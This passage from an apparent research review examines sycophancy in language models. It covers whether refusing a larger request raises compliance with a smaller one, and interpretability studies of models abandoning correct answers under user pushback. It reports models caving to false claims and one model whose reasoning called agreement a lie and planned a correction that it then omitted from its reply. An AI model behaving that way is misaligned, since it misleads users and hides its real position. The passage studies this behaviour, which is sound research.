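| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
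| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Compared with asking directly, the larger request clearly raised compliance in four Claude models and lowered it in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small changes in the other two models could be due to chance. Jordan uses the direct request as the baseline and says the technique backfires on some models.

The harmless exchange suggests a different interpretation of those failures. It lowered compliance in all nine models, and every model complied at least slightly more after the larger request than after the harmless exchange. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell to 1.7% after the larger request and to 0.7% after it answered a factual question. Its refusal of the larger request may therefore have had little to do with the drop. Any earlier exchange might have had the same effect, or perhaps a model that has just given facts holds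 the next question to a factual standard. Jordan didn't include a harmless exchange on an unrelated topic, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.

The unrelated larger request tests whether the subject of the refusal matters. In Opus 5, it raised compliance by 16.8 points, to about 46%, and the related request raised it by another 20 points, so nearly half of the total increase came from refusing something unrelated. The unrelated request also raised compliance in Opus 4.5, but lowered it in five models by 11.8 to 30.5 points. All nine models complied more after the related request than after the unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points.

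A model that only copied its last refusal should have refused the smaller request too. Jordan suggests that models instead follow the policy expressed in their refusal, which covers only some requests. For example, a model that refuses to present a ranking as fact can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, but a refusal to write a set of instructions also covers a shorter set.

A second experiment gives this idea some support. Jordan took requests from public tests, choosing ones that six of the models sometimes refused. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Placing a refused, larger version of the request earlier in the conversation didn't significantly raise compliance in any model, and in Opus 5 compliance fell by 13.3 points. Jordan also rewrote 265 of the refused requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and models answered 263 of them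 in all four attempts. This shows that the content of a request matters a lot, but it doesn't show that a refusal's scope carries over, because the rewritten requests didn't follow an earlier refusal.

Scope also can't explain why the models differ so much. One possible reason is how they refuse. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals with an offer to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. In the second experiment, the smaller request succeeded more often when such an offer already covered it. But the offers no longer helped predict success once Jordan accounted for what was requested and whether the model had really refused the larger version.

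The main results come from 60 requests of one kind, which Jordan selected because Opus 5 sometimes refused them. The test also differs from a swap experiment in two ways. The user's first message changes along with the model's reply, so a user who retreats to a smaller request may simply seem more reasonable. And an opinion about an institution isn't necessarily something the model should have withheld, so giving one doesn't count as a concession. A closer test would keep both user messages fixed and insert one of two refusals between them. The assistant would decline either to judge institutions at all or only to call a ranking objective. If scope matters, the model should be more willing to give the opinion after the narrower refusal.

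## Evidence from inside the model

With an open model, researchers can study the computation that produced a reply as well as the reply itself. This could show whether the model gives way because of the user's objections or because of its own earlier concessions.

A language model processes text in layers. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that encode what the model has computed so far. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers use patching to find which parts affect the answer. They run the model on two versions of a prompt, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. If copying a head's output from a run without pressure into a run with pressure restores the correct answer, that head helped cause the model to change its answer under pressure.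 Reading activations without altering them shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

### Conceding and resisting as separate states

Simhi and colleagues recorded activations at the first token of each reply, then measured the angle between the average for replies that showed a behaviour and the average for replies that didn't. Depending on the model and dataset, the angle was 14.6 to 28.2 degrees for sycophancy, 34.0 to 66.5 for refusal and 6.4 to 13.9 for invented facts. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, behaviours with wider angles tended to persist more from one reply to the next (a rank correlation of 0.78). They describe a wide angle as a "geometric trap" that holds a model in its current behaviour.

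A wide angle alone can't be enough to make a behaviour persist, however, because shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence but hardly changed the angles. A simpler explanation of the correlation is that models distinguish sharply between dangerous and harmless requests, which makes the angle for refusal wide, while the grouping of similar requests makes refusals persist. Most of the correlation comes from such differences between kinds of behaviour. Within sycophancy, average persistence was lower when the user was wrong than when the user was right, even though the average angle was wider (24.8 degrees compared with 21.6).

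Another of their measurements comes closer to detecting the previous reply's influence. If that reply still affects a model that switches behaviour, the model's activations might turn through less than the full angle. On average they turned through 77% of it, but when the user was wrong they turned through 98% to 100%. In that case, the closest to ordinary sycophancy, the measure therefore showed almost no influence from the previous reply. Simhi and colleagues suggest that models gave way so rarely there that their activations drifted towards resistance. That could explain the full turn back to resistance, but not the equally full turn towards giving way.

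### Attention to earlier replies

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, measured where AI agents direct their attention in mazes, web shops and similar tasks. As the history grew, the share of attention on the agent's own earlier replies rose steadily, while the share on the user's turns, which here held the results of the agent's actions, stayed about the same. Much of the attention followed a diagonal pattern, in which the tenth token of a new reply, for example, attended heavily to tokens near the tenth position in earlier replies.

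If the same happened under pushback, the model's concessions would receive more and more attention relative to the user's complaints. This would fit the record explanation, but a large attention weight doesn't prove a large effect on the answer. The diagonal pattern also looks more like copying a template than following a precedent. To follow its decision on Sydney as a precedent, the model would need the content of that decision, wherever it appears in the reply.

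Wan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions it chose with a short history over those it chose with a long one. Diagonal attention fell by about 11%, and the average task score rose by about 4 points. Training changes many things at once, so the fall in attention may not have caused the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B gained less than one point in most of the same comparisons. None of these tasks included a user who objected to a correct answer.

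### Heads that carry the user's answer

The best internal evidence for the pressure explanation comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They gave three open models multiple-choice science questions and kept those that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user added, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They then patched activations from the run without an opinion into the run with one. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the user's answer. The share of the original preference that a patch restores is

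$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it undoes the opinion's effect completely.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the final position in the prompt around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. A small set of heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy and lowered accuracy on plain questions only slightly. The heads also responded when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, so they weren't just copying a letter.

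Chen and colleagues repeated the patching in a two-turn conversation, where the model first answered correctly and the user then rejected the answer and proposed another. Eight of the ten early heads with the largest effects were the same as in the single-turn test, and across all the early heads, the effects in the two tests correlated at 0.73. The single-turn prompt contains no earlier reply and the two-turn conversation contains only a correct one, so a model can give way through these heads without having conceded earlier. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that most models that give way do so the first time the user pushes back.

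The result doesn't show what happens after a concession. The first concession might make the same heads respond more strongly to the user's next message. An assistant turn containing "the answer is B" might also activate them directly, since it is a statement of opinion too. In either case, the earlier concession would affect the model through the same heads as user pressure, so finding those heads active wouldn't show which caused the next concession.

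The overlap also depends on the user naming an answer. When the user said only, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", four of the top ten heads were the same, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Several of the heads specific to this kind of pushback encoded the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. The split matches Huang and Zhang's observation that a model's response to a stated opinion was a poor predictor of its response to a bare challenge.

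The study doesn't test where the correct answer that these heads suppress comes from. The heads might take it from the assistant's earlier reply, or the model might work it out again from the question. If the heads suppress whatever the assistant last said, a bare challenge after a concession should push the model away from the concession. If they suppress the answer the model works out for itself, the same challenge should make it give way again.

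### Studies that include both sides of the conversation

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) comes close to separating the effect of the user's message from that of the assistant's. In its two-turn test, a user challenges a correct answer, a fixed assistant reply follows, and the model may then abandon the answer. When the researchers blocked attention to both the challenge and the fixed reply in six chosen layers, the retraction rate fell from 37% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 1% in Gemma-2-2b. Blocking six random layers changed nothing. Because the two messages were blocked together, either could have caused the retractions, and a simple next step would be to block each separately.

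*Not Just RLHF* (2026) showed a model four answers to a question, as either user text or assistant text, and varied how many were wrong, from none to all four. Assistant text had a large effect once two of the answers were wrong, whereas user text did so only when nearly all were wrong. Patching restored the correct answer at the same depth in both cases, around layers 14 to 18. Text in the assistant's role therefore seems to influence the model more, even though the model processes both kinds in the same layers. The four answers were separate opinions rather than a history of giving way, so this result isn't evidence about the effect of a model's own concessions.

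In another study, the user's latest message seems to matter more than the earlier conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how close a model's activations are to those of its usual assistant character. In long conversations, the content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on this scale, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. The paper concludes that the latest message has more influence than the model's previous position on the scale.

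The two figures don't establish that. If only the latest message mattered and consecutive messages were unrelated, the latest message should explain 26% to 39% of the change in position, about half the share it explains of the position itself. The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that consecutive messages were similar. The simulated user was also responding to the model, so the latest message may partly reflect the model's earlier replies. And the scale measures departures from the assistant character, but an assistant can be sycophantic without departing from it.

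The internal changes that reduce sycophancy affect useful concessions as well as harmful ones. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, reducing attention to a user's suggestion also removed the benefit of correct suggestions. *Room to Reconsider* tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Where this had any effect, it changed caving and useful correction together. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no pattern suitable for such steering in the two models it tested.

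### Does the model still represent the correct answer?

An assistant might keep conceding because its first concession changed what it treats as true. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested whether models that give in still represent the facts behind their original answer. For example, an agent had to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. It first answered alone, and then three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody mentioned Spain, the intermediate fact needed to reach the correct answer, Madrid.

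When the agent answered again, the researchers translated its activations into the words it was closest to producing. They measured how often the premise was among the top 100 of these words and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. In some runs they also replaced the agent's first answer with "(answer submitted)", similar to the neutral filler in a swap experiment. The readings in the table cover only agents that gave in.

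| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise reading, visible | Premise reading, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When their first answer was hidden, agents in all four models still represented the premise while stating the majority's answer, so they must have worked out the premise from the question. Three of the models gave in to the majority less often when they could see their own correct answer, and for Qwen3.5-4B the drop was very large. Llama gave in more often when it could see its answer.

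A model can represent Spain without believing that the answer is Madrid, as Ni and Zou point out. To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, they added its pattern to the activations of agents that had given in. At the best strength, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they added the pattern for an unrelated place. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. A low reading for the premise is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator simply told the agents which answer to report, the premise almost disappeared from three of the models, although nobody had given them a reason to change their minds.

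Another test followed Qwen3.5-4B through several rounds. Among agents that gave in every time, the premise reading fell from 0.86 in the first round to 0.54 in the third. Repeated concessions might have weakened it, but the other agents also repeated their claim, and short summaries replaced the earlier rounds. As with an ordinary transcript, the test can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of the recorded concessions.

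*SPINE* used a judge model to check the reasoning that some models write before they reply. The judge looked for the correct position at the turn where each model first fully adopted the user's false claim or stereotype. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases, depending on the model and the type of question. The lowest share was Claude Sonnet 5's on false claims (26 of 52), while DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the correct position in 76 of 92. In one conversation about how traffic lights detect cars, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply.

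*SPINE* treats this as a sign that the model chooses to please the user. The reasoning does show that the correct position was available, but written reasoning may not reveal what determined the reply. The model had also stated that position in its earlier replies, so it could have been repeating it.

Together, the two studies make it unlikely that models generally concede because they no longer represent the correct answer. They provide less evidence about the effects of a concession on later turns. *SPINE* ends each conversation at the first full concession, and most of the readings in *Silent Dissent* come from the moment when the agent first concedes. A model could concede while still representing the truth, then begin to represent the false claim as true in the next turn, when its concession is part of the input.

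In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in Gemma 3 27B's activations that separated true answers from false ones on ordinary yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant made increasingly strange claims about chakras and finally called itself a god. The pattern reversed on questions about chakras, so that false answers looked true, but stayed roughly the same on general science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones.

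Gemma hadn't written any of this conversation, but the results were similar when the researchers repeated a different conversation, about consciousness, with Gemma's own replies. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the pattern switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. A record of concessions might likewise give the model the role of an assistant that agrees. However, the users' messages in these conversations also encouraged the strange claims, and the assistant didn't resist those claims in any version.

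### Measuring the record effect inside a model

None of these internal studies compares a record of concessions with a record of resistance under the same pushback. The twenty-question quiz could provide that comparison. An experimenter would run an open model on the quiz's conceding and resisting versions, each with four objections, and record the activations just before the model answers yes or no about Vancouver.

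Patching could then locate the record effect. Suppose that the log-odds of yes are 0.5 after concessions and −0.8 after resistance, a gap of 1.3. The experimenter copies one head's output from the resisting version into the conceding one. If the log-odds fall to −0.15, that head accounts for half of the gap. To find the heads that respond to pressure, the experimenter would keep the record fixed and patch between versions with the student's objections and with neutral remarks of the same length. Different lists of heads would mean that the model has a separate route for its own concessions, while matching lists would mean that the record probably strengthens the user's influence or produces a similar effect.

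As a second test, the experimenter could block attention to the assistant's earlier replies in one run and to the student's objections in another. The block has to apply to every later token, not just the last one, because the activations at the student's third objection already contain information about the replies before it.

The experimenter could also check whether the concessions had changed how the model represents the fact that Vancouver isn't the capital. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model's internal patterns for truth can reverse during a conversation, so the experimenter would have to identify the pattern from conversations of the same kind, using facts that neither the student nor the assistant had disputed. If the model still represented the fact correctly but allowed the point, it probably wasn't treating its concession on Sydney as evidence about capitals.

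Either copying or precedent could still explain that result. To separate them, the experimenter would attribute the same concessions to another marker and repeat the patching. If some heads produced the record effect only when the concessions were the assistant's own, that would be the first internal evidence of precedent.
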